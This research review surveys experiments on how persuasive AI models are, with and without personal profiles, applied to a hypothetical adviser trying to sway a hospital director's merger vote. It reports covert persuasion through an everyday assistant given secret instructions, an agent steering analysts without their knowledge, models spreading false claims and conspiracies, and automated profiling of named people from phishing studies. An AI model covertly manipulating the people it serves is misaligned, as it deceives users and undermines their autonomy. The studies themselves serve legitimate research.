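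The gain in the second experiment is weaker evidence for AI personalization than it looks, because it combines AI and human posts. The AI posts were the same as before, while the human posts were new and written by ordinary people for readers like themselves. The researchers found no clear difference in the gain between the two, so they cannot attribute it to either one. Readers of the AI posts rated the personalized and generic versions almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

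Wrong personalization lowered those ratings more consistently than it lowered donations. In both experiments, people found AI posts less persuasive when the model had written them for the wrong kind of reader. In the second, the average rating fell to 4.55. Wrong personalization did not clearly lower the ratings of human posts, perhaps because the human writers relied less on the profile.

*Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* reports a larger test of behavior, a field experiment on retirement savings, although the writing was not personalized. The experiment sent 18,288 customers a message about extra contributions, framed at random as a loss to avoid or a gain to win, and 791 decided to contribute. The researchers estimated that 829 would have contributed if everyone had received the loss message, but only 783 if women had received the loss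 message and men the gain message. People responded differently to the two messages, but gender was a poor guide to who would respond to which.

Some of the progress in AI persuasion may have little to do with personalization. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to judge AI and human advertisements written for particular personalities, and 51.1% preferred the AI versions, close to an even split. In a second study, 800 people compared AI and human advertisements built on general principles such as appeals to authority, and 59.1% preferred the AI versions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies differed in other ways and neither compared a personalized advertisement with a generic one.

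*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from a conversation rather than a one-way message, so the pooled figure cannot show whether a matched letter persuades better than a generic one. The literature search ended in May 2025, so the analysis also leaves out every model released since then.

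### Which limits matter for one director

The experiments differ most from the adviser's case in how little the model knew about each reader.

| Study | What the researchers used about each reader | What they measured | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | One to four traits | Attitude | One trait: 70% more than the best single advertisement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Attitude | 1.4 points less than generic, within chance |
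| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political facts | Attitude | No clear difference from generic |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Ratings and stated spending | Clear gain over generic for a trip, not for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT study | One personality trait | Ratings | 0.03 points on a five-point scale per standard deviation |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | No gain over generic, then 2.6% of the bonus |

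None of these researchers gave the model anything a reader had written, or a decision the reader had made on a similar question. More information might still help, even though nine facts worked no better than one in the GPT-4 experiment, because a person's age, education and party are indirect clues to what that person cares about. The university minutes record the director's own reason for voting against a large debt. If any kind of personal information makes a letter more persuasive, a stated reason like this is a good candidate, but these experiments did not test it.

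The folder also gives the adviser more ways to be wrong, since he may know how she voted but misread why. Perhaps she opposed the university's bond issue because enrollment was falling, and would not object to the same debt at a growing hospital group. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages based on false facts had half the effect of generic ones, which roughly indicates how much a bad inference might weaken a message.

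The length of the messages matters less. Participants read either GPT-4's first attempt at a message, about 200 words long, or a social media post of at most 280 characters. The adviser's letter will be longer and more carefully revised, but the same effort would improve a generic letter too, and so would a newer model. Either makes the folder more valuable only if it improves the personalized letter more than the generic one. A longer letter might do that, since it has room to answer several of her particular objections, but nobody in these studies tried it.

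The participants were also strangers to the persuader, so the results probably overstate how much he could sway the director. Researchers paid them to read a message about an issue for which most had no responsibility, and usually asked for their opinions minutes later. The director knows who sent the letter, has read the merger documents, can ask the hospital group's lawyers about any claim, and will vote weeks after the letter arrives. I expect both a generic and a personalized letter to move her less than such messages moved the participants.

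However much the adviser knows about the reader, he cannot find out through a letter that he has misread her, because she has no chance to tell him as she could in a conversation.

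## Experiments on conversations in which the AI knows its partner

Suppose the undecided director talks with a model about the merger instead of reading a letter. If the model misreads her vote against the university's bond issue, she can correct it. But the folder on her may matter less, because the model can ask what worries her.

The results of the two best-known experiments on this question seem to conflict. In one, GPT-4 clearly beat human debaters only when it had some facts about its opponent. In the other, which had about 85 times as many participants, personal information added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation.

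### Debates against GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 900 people in the United States to debate online. Each person first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then paired each person at random with GPT-4 or another participant, and assigned them a side to argue on one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see this personal information about the person they were debating. Each debate lasted ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

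Salvi and colleagues report their results as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 40% chance equals odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81% gives 1.21, which is a chance of about 55%. This is easy to confuse with an 81% increase in the chance itself, which would take it to about 72%.

The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who lacked the six facts. The odds are those of agreeing more with the opponent's side by the end of the debate. The last column shows what the chance of this would be for someone who had a 40% chance with that human.

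| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | A 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 55% (46% to 63%) |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 45% (36% to 54%) |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 36% (28% to 45%) |

Salvi and colleagues also express the first result by saying that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents. People's views moved very little. In an earlier version with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), those who debated GPT-4 with the six facts moved an average of 0.14 points toward its side. Those who debated a human without the facts moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, perhaps because defending their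 own side had convinced them of it. More than half of GPT-4's advantage therefore came from its opponents not hardening their views in this way.

None of these comparisons with humans shows whether the six facts helped, because GPT-4 may debate better than most people even without them. Testing their effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, the researchers reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, they published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, and the correct P-value is 0.07. The researchers now advise caution about crediting personalization for GPT-4's advantage.

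Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had already overstated the study's result in *Tailored Truths*, which says that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. The 81% is a comparison with humans. Their own experiment had only 33 participants, and its most successful chatbot combined personal information with invented statistics, so its success is weak evidence that the personal information helped.

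If the six facts did help GPT-4, it is unclear how. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between its personalized and unpersonalized arguments. They suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised. The adviser plans to use the director's folder in the same way when he leads with debt.

### Three ways of using personal information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. They could leave after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

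In the simplest kind of personalization, the model's prompt included the person's initial rating and a short explanation of it in their own words.

Another used fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on chosen examples, in this case about 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people. Around half came with personal information, including the rating, the written explanation and nine further facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and how much the issue mattered to the person.

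The most elaborate kind used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. In a random half of these conversations, the reward model also received the personal information.

Averaged over all three, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a conversation without personalization at 8.5 points. No single method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Personalization therefore probably helps a little on average, but too little to matter much to the adviser. If he estimates the director's support for the merger at 47.5, with a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 0.43 points would raise her chance of voting yes from 40% to about 42%.

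This result is more relevant to the director than the earlier work on demographics because the model had people's own written reasons, like the one in the university minutes. Having those reasons in advance barely helped it, perhaps because most people would have told it the same reasons within a turn or two.

The reward model resembles an adviser who writes many drafts and sends the one he expects to suit the director best. Personal information should improve such predictions, but it added little, which suggests that it would not help the adviser much either. However, all the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that this left the reward model less variety to choose from. The adviser's drafts could differ more if, for example, one opened with debt and another with patient care.

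### What mattered more than personal information

The same experiments measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Adding a reward model to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
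| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The figure for computation is a trend across models of very different sizes. The trend was clear among open-source models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among the commercial models, which differ in many other respects. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.50-point gap between them must come mostly from how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. That gap is about eight times the gain from personal information, so an adviser might do better to spend his forty hours comparing models than reading more of the director's speeches.

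Fine-tuning a model on successful conversations did not clearly make it more persuasive, but using a reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. However, the reward model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations, and the adviser has no such collection.

The fact-heavy prompt would take a minute to copy. It produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate only 62% of the time with the fact-heavy prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts.

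Participants in a nine-minute chat had little opportunity to check what the model told them, but the director can have any claim checked. One false figure about the chain's debts could lose the adviser far more than the 2 points he hoped to gain. He would also gain nothing by lying on purpose. When the researchers told a large open-source model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

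Two of the prompts resembled personalization. One instructed the model to fit its case to the person's moral values, and the other to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. Both did worse than the basic prompt. Perhaps the model had less time to offer facts, or perhaps it did the listening badly. A model that spends the first half of a short conversation getting to know a director may therefore be less persuasive.

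Holding a conversation increased persuasion more than using personal information did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. In the smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a message. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect, so some of it might last the three weeks until the merger vote.

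Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the conversations expected to be the most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and personalization. These moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Why both results can be right

The 81% from the debates is a comparison with humans, so the figure to compare with the 0.43 points from the British conversations is the corrected 48.7%, whose interval includes zero.

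The outcomes also use different scales, but they can be roughly converted. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain of 0.43 points in Britain raises the odds of greater agreement by about 4%, which lies inside the interval from the debates. The debates are also compatible with a far larger gain, because the researchers held only 150 debates with each kind of opponent.

The true gains may still differ, since the models had different information and different chances to learn more. In the debates, researchers assigned people a side at random, so their arguments revealed little about what they believed. GPT-4 had only three short turns and could not have a natural conversation. The six facts may have been its best source of information about its opponent. In Britain, people expressed their own views, so a model that lacked their written explanations could learn much of the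 same information from the conversation.

The director might fall in between. She has her own opinion of the merger, but because the vote is contested, she may not want to reveal it to the larger chain's chatbot. If she gives polite, empty answers, the model will learn little, and the folder could matter more than the British average suggests.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations moved preferences between the candidates by about 3 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and about 10 points in the other two countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so their situation was closer to the director's than if the persuasion had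 been hidden.

The Polish experiment included versions of the model with one feature removed. The effect on candidate preference fell by about 78% when the model did not use facts and evidence. Removing personalization did not significantly change the effect on candidate preference or on whom people said they would vote for.

The one exception was turnout. The full version of the model arguing for the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. Removing personalization reduced this effect by 5.2 points, which eliminated it. The model arguing for his rival, Karol Nawrocki, did not raise turnout among Nawrocki's supporters even with personalization, so the experiment offers no second case to check the result against. An effect on turnout would matter more to a campaign than to the adviser, since directors rarely miss a merger vote.

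The study also illustrates how easily researchers can overrate personalization. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the model always had the participant's stated political preferences in three of the study's experiments, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. When another experiment added a group without personalization, the advantage was not significant. One possible reason for the earlier result is that a model can personalize more easily when its partner is talkative and open, and such people may be easier to persuade anyway.

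### Background, memory and bodily signals

Several studies from 2026 used newer models or other kinds of personal information, and some also examined whether personalization makes people trust the model more.

Yazan and colleagues tested a superficial kind of tailoring, in which a model explains its case in terms of a person's job or hobbies. They asked 407 people in the UK to judge a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants read a recommendation from experts, then talked with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The chatbot used the same arguments with everyone. With some people, it said it would explain the arguments in light of their background, then added suitable analogies. With some, it was also warm, using praise and emojis.

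The plain, neutral chatbot lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. References to a person's background made a neutral chatbot about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Warmth alone reduced persuasiveness by a similar amount, but a chatbot with both features was not clearly less persuasive than the plain one. Neither feature changed how much people trusted the chatbot or had a detectable effect on their decisions about the budget. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds.

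Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references may have made the intent to persuade more obvious or diluted the arguments with irrelevant material. Neither explanation has been tested, but the adviser should take both seriously. If a chatbot tells the director it will explain the merger "as one finance chief to another", it adds nothing to its case and reminds her that someone has studied her.

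In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another's received a description of the person based on a survey about personality, life events and habits, which took a median of 26 minutes. A control group's model received no information about them. The researchers asked people whether they would follow the model's advice, but did not measure persuasion on an issue.

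Personalization did not make people feel closer to the model or rate it as more competent, the two measures in the study nearest to trust. Both ratings rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated contact seems to have mattered more than the information the model had about each person. After the first session, people in both personalized groups were about 0.4 standard deviations less willing than the control group to follow the model's advice. The model with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalize probably caused the difference. The gap narrowed over the following days.

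Memory may have had a subtler effect on how much people disclosed. By the researchers' count, people revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the increase was faster when the model remembered earlier conversations. They did not report noticing this. If the director talked with such a model every evening for a week, she might reveal details that the adviser could not have found in her speeches. But she would have to want to talk to it, and a week is a third of the time before the vote.

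A model might also respond to signals a person does not mean to send. *Sensed but Not Told* reports an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

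Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale with the measurements than without them. Across all the conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further toward the model's side when it had the measurements. That would be almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than the gain from personal information in the British experiments, but the interval runs from 1 to 18. After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, while the difference in opinion change did not clearly shrink. The researchers did not measure trust.

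It is doubtful that the bodily measurements themselves made the model more persuasive. The model received extra instructions together with the measurements, and it became more assertive. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question, compared with 92% when it had no measurements. A more assertive style might be more persuasive with any partner. The researchers could have tested this by giving the model another person's heart rate. For now, the result is a reason to run a larger experiment. Even if the effect is real, the adviser is unlikely to get the director to wear a headset.

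### Learning about the director by talking to her

A model can also build a profile from what its partner says. Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated people in *Ψ-Bench*. One language model played a client with a detailed personality, another tried to persuade it, and an AI judge scored the result. When the persuader could read the client's full profile, its persuasion scores rose by an average of 18%. An inaccurate profile had little effect. The researchers then trained a separate model to guess the profile from the conversation, and this also made the persuaders more successful.

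In one conversation, the client mentioned working as a lab technician. The persuader took this as a sign that the client thought scientifically, and it changed its argument. A model could do the same with the director. If she asked twice about the interest rate on the chain's bonds, it could infer that debt mattered to her, even without the university minutes.

The 18% gain probably overstates how much a profile would help in persuading a real person. A simulated client follows its profile, so a persuader that reads the profile largely knows how the client will respond. The director's folder records only her past behavior, and she may act differently in future. Han and colleagues compared simulated clients with the five real people they were based on, and the scores correlated only moderately (0.45 to 0.50).

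None of these researchers gave a model a long, researched record of one named person. Akbulut and colleagues came closest with their survey, but the participants chose what to disclose in it. The adviser's folder covers thirty years, and he compiled it without the director's help. It may contain things she would never tell a chatbot, such as which colleagues she deferred to and which promises she later regretted. It may also contain a lot that she would readily tell a chatbot in the first five minutes of a conversation.

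To find out what such a folder adds, researchers could recruit people with long public records and have a model talk with each of them about a decision in their own field. The model would have the person's own folder in one group, a stranger's in another and none in a third. If opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a gain of 2 points reliably would take around 1,600 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for starting opinions. Recruiting that many would be difficult, because few people with such records, such as retired finance chiefs, sign up for paid online surveys.

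## How persuasive AI is without a profile

The adviser could have a strong model talk with the undecided director without giving it the director's profile. This may make the model only slightly less persuasive, because personal information added less than half a point in the British conversations. In newer experiments, AI models beat skilled human persuaders by 4 to 6 points.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

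*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI models with unusually persuasive people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 paid volunteers held 18,978 text conversations, each with a model or a person, without being told which. In the first three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, argued from facts, following the prompt that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

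The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. Experts could research their issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

In the first two experiments, the models moved people by an average of 13.9 points, and no individual human did better. The models beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Within each group of humans, the standard deviation in persuasiveness was only about 0.7 points, so hiring the best debater instead of an average one would have gained very little.

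The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the same experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI models to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
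|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The limited AI only tied with the coached debaters, so the AI's advantage over them without those limits seems to come from how much it can write in a short time rather than from a deeper understanding of the person it is talking to.

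In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. So AI can affect what people do with real money, although giving away part of a pound is a much easier decision than approving a merger.

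### Why the number of claims seems to matter

Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation on average, while the limited AI made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

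This is good evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of the claims, because the randomly assigned limits on speed and length changed several things at once, including how long people waited for a reply. The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people: each claim might add a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or a persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to make the one that matters to the listener.

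If the last of these is right, a long list of claims can partly replace a profile. The adviser reads the university minutes to learn that he should talk about debt, but a model that makes 37 claims about a merger will probably mention debt anyway. That might help explain why personal information has added so little to conversations. A profile should then be most useful when there is room for only a few points, as in a two-minute phone call. Researchers could test this by giving personal information to both limited and unrestricted models.

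The importance of speed also suggests that AI has less of an advantage in letters. The debaters had to write every message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. The adviser has three weeks, so he can fit 37 accurate claims into a memo without a model, although a model would save him time. The results apply more directly if the director agrees to a live chat, or if a friend of hers types what a model suggests.

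Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that a prompt to argue from facts made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. With GPT-4.1, that prompt shifted support by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for a plain prompt. An adviser would do well to test the prompt on the model he plans to use.

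Chen and colleagues also compared AI with real campaign advertisements. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation lasted seven turns, so some of the difference may be due to the extra time people spent on the issue.

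### False claims persuade too

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also left people feeling just as well informed as true ones did.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing against it was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. But when the prompt told a model to use only accurate information, it was far less able to promote conspiracies. Later corrections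 also reversed the false beliefs.

The director can have claims checked, but only those she remembers or doubts. If a model makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, she will probably check the three or four that seem most important, and an error in the others may go unnoticed. A transcript would make checking much easier, so she should insist on keeping one.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who returned, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking with a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

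A campaign that contacts voters in spring will have lost most of its effect by the November election. This decay matters much less to a persuader who can choose when to approach a single decision-maker, because the effect only has to last until the board votes. A director who changes her mind months after approving a hospital merger will be too late to stop it.

A rough calculation shows how much timing could matter. Suppose the adviser again estimates her support for the merger at 47.5, with a standard deviation of 10, which gives her a 40% chance of voting yes. If she responded like the volunteers and talked with the model ten months before the vote, the remaining 1.9 points would raise her chance to 48%. In the earlier British experiments, people kept about 40% of the effect after a month, so a conversation a month before the vote would leave about 5 points and a 60% chance. If she talked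 with the model the evening before and kept the full 12.9 points, her chance would be 85%.

The volunteers' numbers are surely too high for her, but the comparison suggests that a late approach could have several times the effect of an early one. It would also leave the opponents no time to reply. But it is riskier, because a director who hears from the larger chain the night before a vote may wonder why it waited, and can ask for a postponement.

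The 1.9-point figure is more relevant for officials whose decisions take longer. A regulator who has to defend a ruling through a year of hearings, for example, needs to stay persuaded, or at least stay committed to what she has already said in public.

### Persuasion hidden in an everyday assistant

Instead of seeking a meeting, a persuader might work through an AI assistant the target already uses. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states and let them use it normally for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

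For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

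Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to increases in the share of people taking the chatbot's side of about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 points for the open conversation. The interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so a large covert effect is unlikely.

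The covert chatbot had few chances to argue, and passing remarks are probably too weak to change many minds anyway. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

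People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A director who became suspicious of her AI assistant could switch to another or ask someone to examine its answers.

These results may understate what a hidden instruction could do to a director before an important vote. The volunteers rarely had a reason to discuss basic income, whereas the director might ask her assistant about the merger every day for three weeks, have it summarize the documents and test her arguments on it. She would be starting the long, detailed conversations in which AI persuades best. Velez and colleagues did not test that situation, so their finding that openings are rare does not apply to it.

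An experiment on professionals gives some reason for concern. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts study data and recommend whether to continue a policy, using an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions). At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. The analysts did not know this, and the agent made an honest case for its side. The analysts chose the agent's favored option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

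The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent preferred it, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.069). When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, though 77% repeated its arguments.

The analysts were doing a task with the agent's help, and some may have accepted its suggestions because the choice seemed unimportant. But directors and officials often rely on this kind of work. If the hospital group's finance staff used an agent to forecast the merged company's debt, the agent's preferences could affect the forecast the director reads, even if she never used AI herself. The adviser doesn't control that agent or the director's assistant, but someone at the company that runs them might.

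### Changing an opinion and changing an action

The adviser wants a vote, but nearly all of these experiments measured opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

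The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. The strategy that produced the most, at 23.7 points, let the model mix all the others, such as asking for small commitments or helping people plan when to act.

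These correlations compare strategies, not individual people, so a person's opinion may still be related to whether that person signs. The correlations are also imprecise. With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the interval for the eight strategies is wider, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. Still, there is little evidence that ranking persuasion methods by their effect on opinions also ranks them by their effect on actions.

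The gap may be smaller for a board vote than for a petition. Someone who supports a petition may still not sign it because signing takes effort. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already agreed, while the effects on opinion were concentrated among those who did not. A director has to vote one way or the other, and voting yes takes no more effort than voting no. An undecided director needs a reason to think the merger is a good idea, so the evidence on opinions is probably the better guide to her vote.

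The evidence on actions is more relevant to the three directors who already favor the merger. The adviser might want one of them to call the undecided director, who would listen to a colleague more readily than to the adviser. A model could help persuade that supporter to call, and the petition results suggest that facts about the merger would not be the best way to do it.

### Getting fourteen minutes of a director's attention

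These effects all depend on people taking part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their volunteers about £12 an hour, and people who would never sign up may respond differently. An adviser cannot pay a director to hear his case, and if she closes the chat after one message, he loses the effect of the other five turns.

The text format also favored AI. In a meeting, a person can talk much faster than the debaters could type, and the director can judge a speaker's standing and manner. The volunteers' partners were strangers, whereas a fellow director she has known for twenty years already has her trust. The experiments do not show that AI could persuade her better than that colleague could, so the adviser's best plan may be to use a model to prepare the colleague to talk to her.

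Her knowledge of hospitals and mergers should also make her harder to persuade. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among volunteers who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and it concerns AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect. The better-informed volunteers were still members of the public, so experiments on officials provide more direct evidence about people with her kind of experience.

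Volunteers who opposed a position changed sides more often than one might expect, with 48% supporting it after talking with AI. Some probably began just below the midpoint, where a small change was enough, and a few might have answered differently the second time even without the conversation. The three directors who oppose the merger have presumably argued against it in front of their colleagues, so they would have more to lose by changing sides than an anonymous volunteer.

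Some commentators doubt that the experimental results carry over to real life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade but thinks it may be harder to turn that ability into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the results carried over, their effects should be visible by now, because campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models. He finds no evidence of such effects.

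That argument is reasonable for elections, where a large effect would be hard to miss. It is weaker for a single director, because a successful private conversation would show up only as one ordinary vote in the minutes, and even the director might not know what had persuaded her.

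## Building a profile of a named person, and its use in fraud experiments

To build his folder on the hospital director, the adviser could spend a month reading about her or ask an AI agent to search for her by name. An agent can now do this search for a few cents and usually finds the right person. It is much better at finding out what she has done than at inferring her personality.

### From public records to a profile

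A person or AI building a profile has to collect public records and statements, check that they belong to the right person, summarize them, and infer things that no document states, such as interests or temperament. Early mistakes affect every later step. For example, if a retired teacher shares the director's name and an AI agent files the teacher's letters to a newspaper under the director, the summary and the inferences will be wrong too. Someone using the profile may not notice, because it will read as smoothly as an accurate one.

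The best figures on errors in profiles of named people come from experiments on spear phishing (sending a fraudulent message written for one recipient). In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for each person, usually stopped after two to five sources, and wrote up the person's interests, work and colleagues. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. 8% covered the right person but contained little information, and 4% described somebody else.

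The researchers evaluated their own tool, and on only about 50 people. Participants had also told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easier to find the right person. The adviser has the same advantage because he already knows the director's career.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started with only work email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of a German university's 7,741 employees (52%). Some of the resulting profiles combined information about different people with similar names. A similar search would almost certainly find information about a company director or a legislator.

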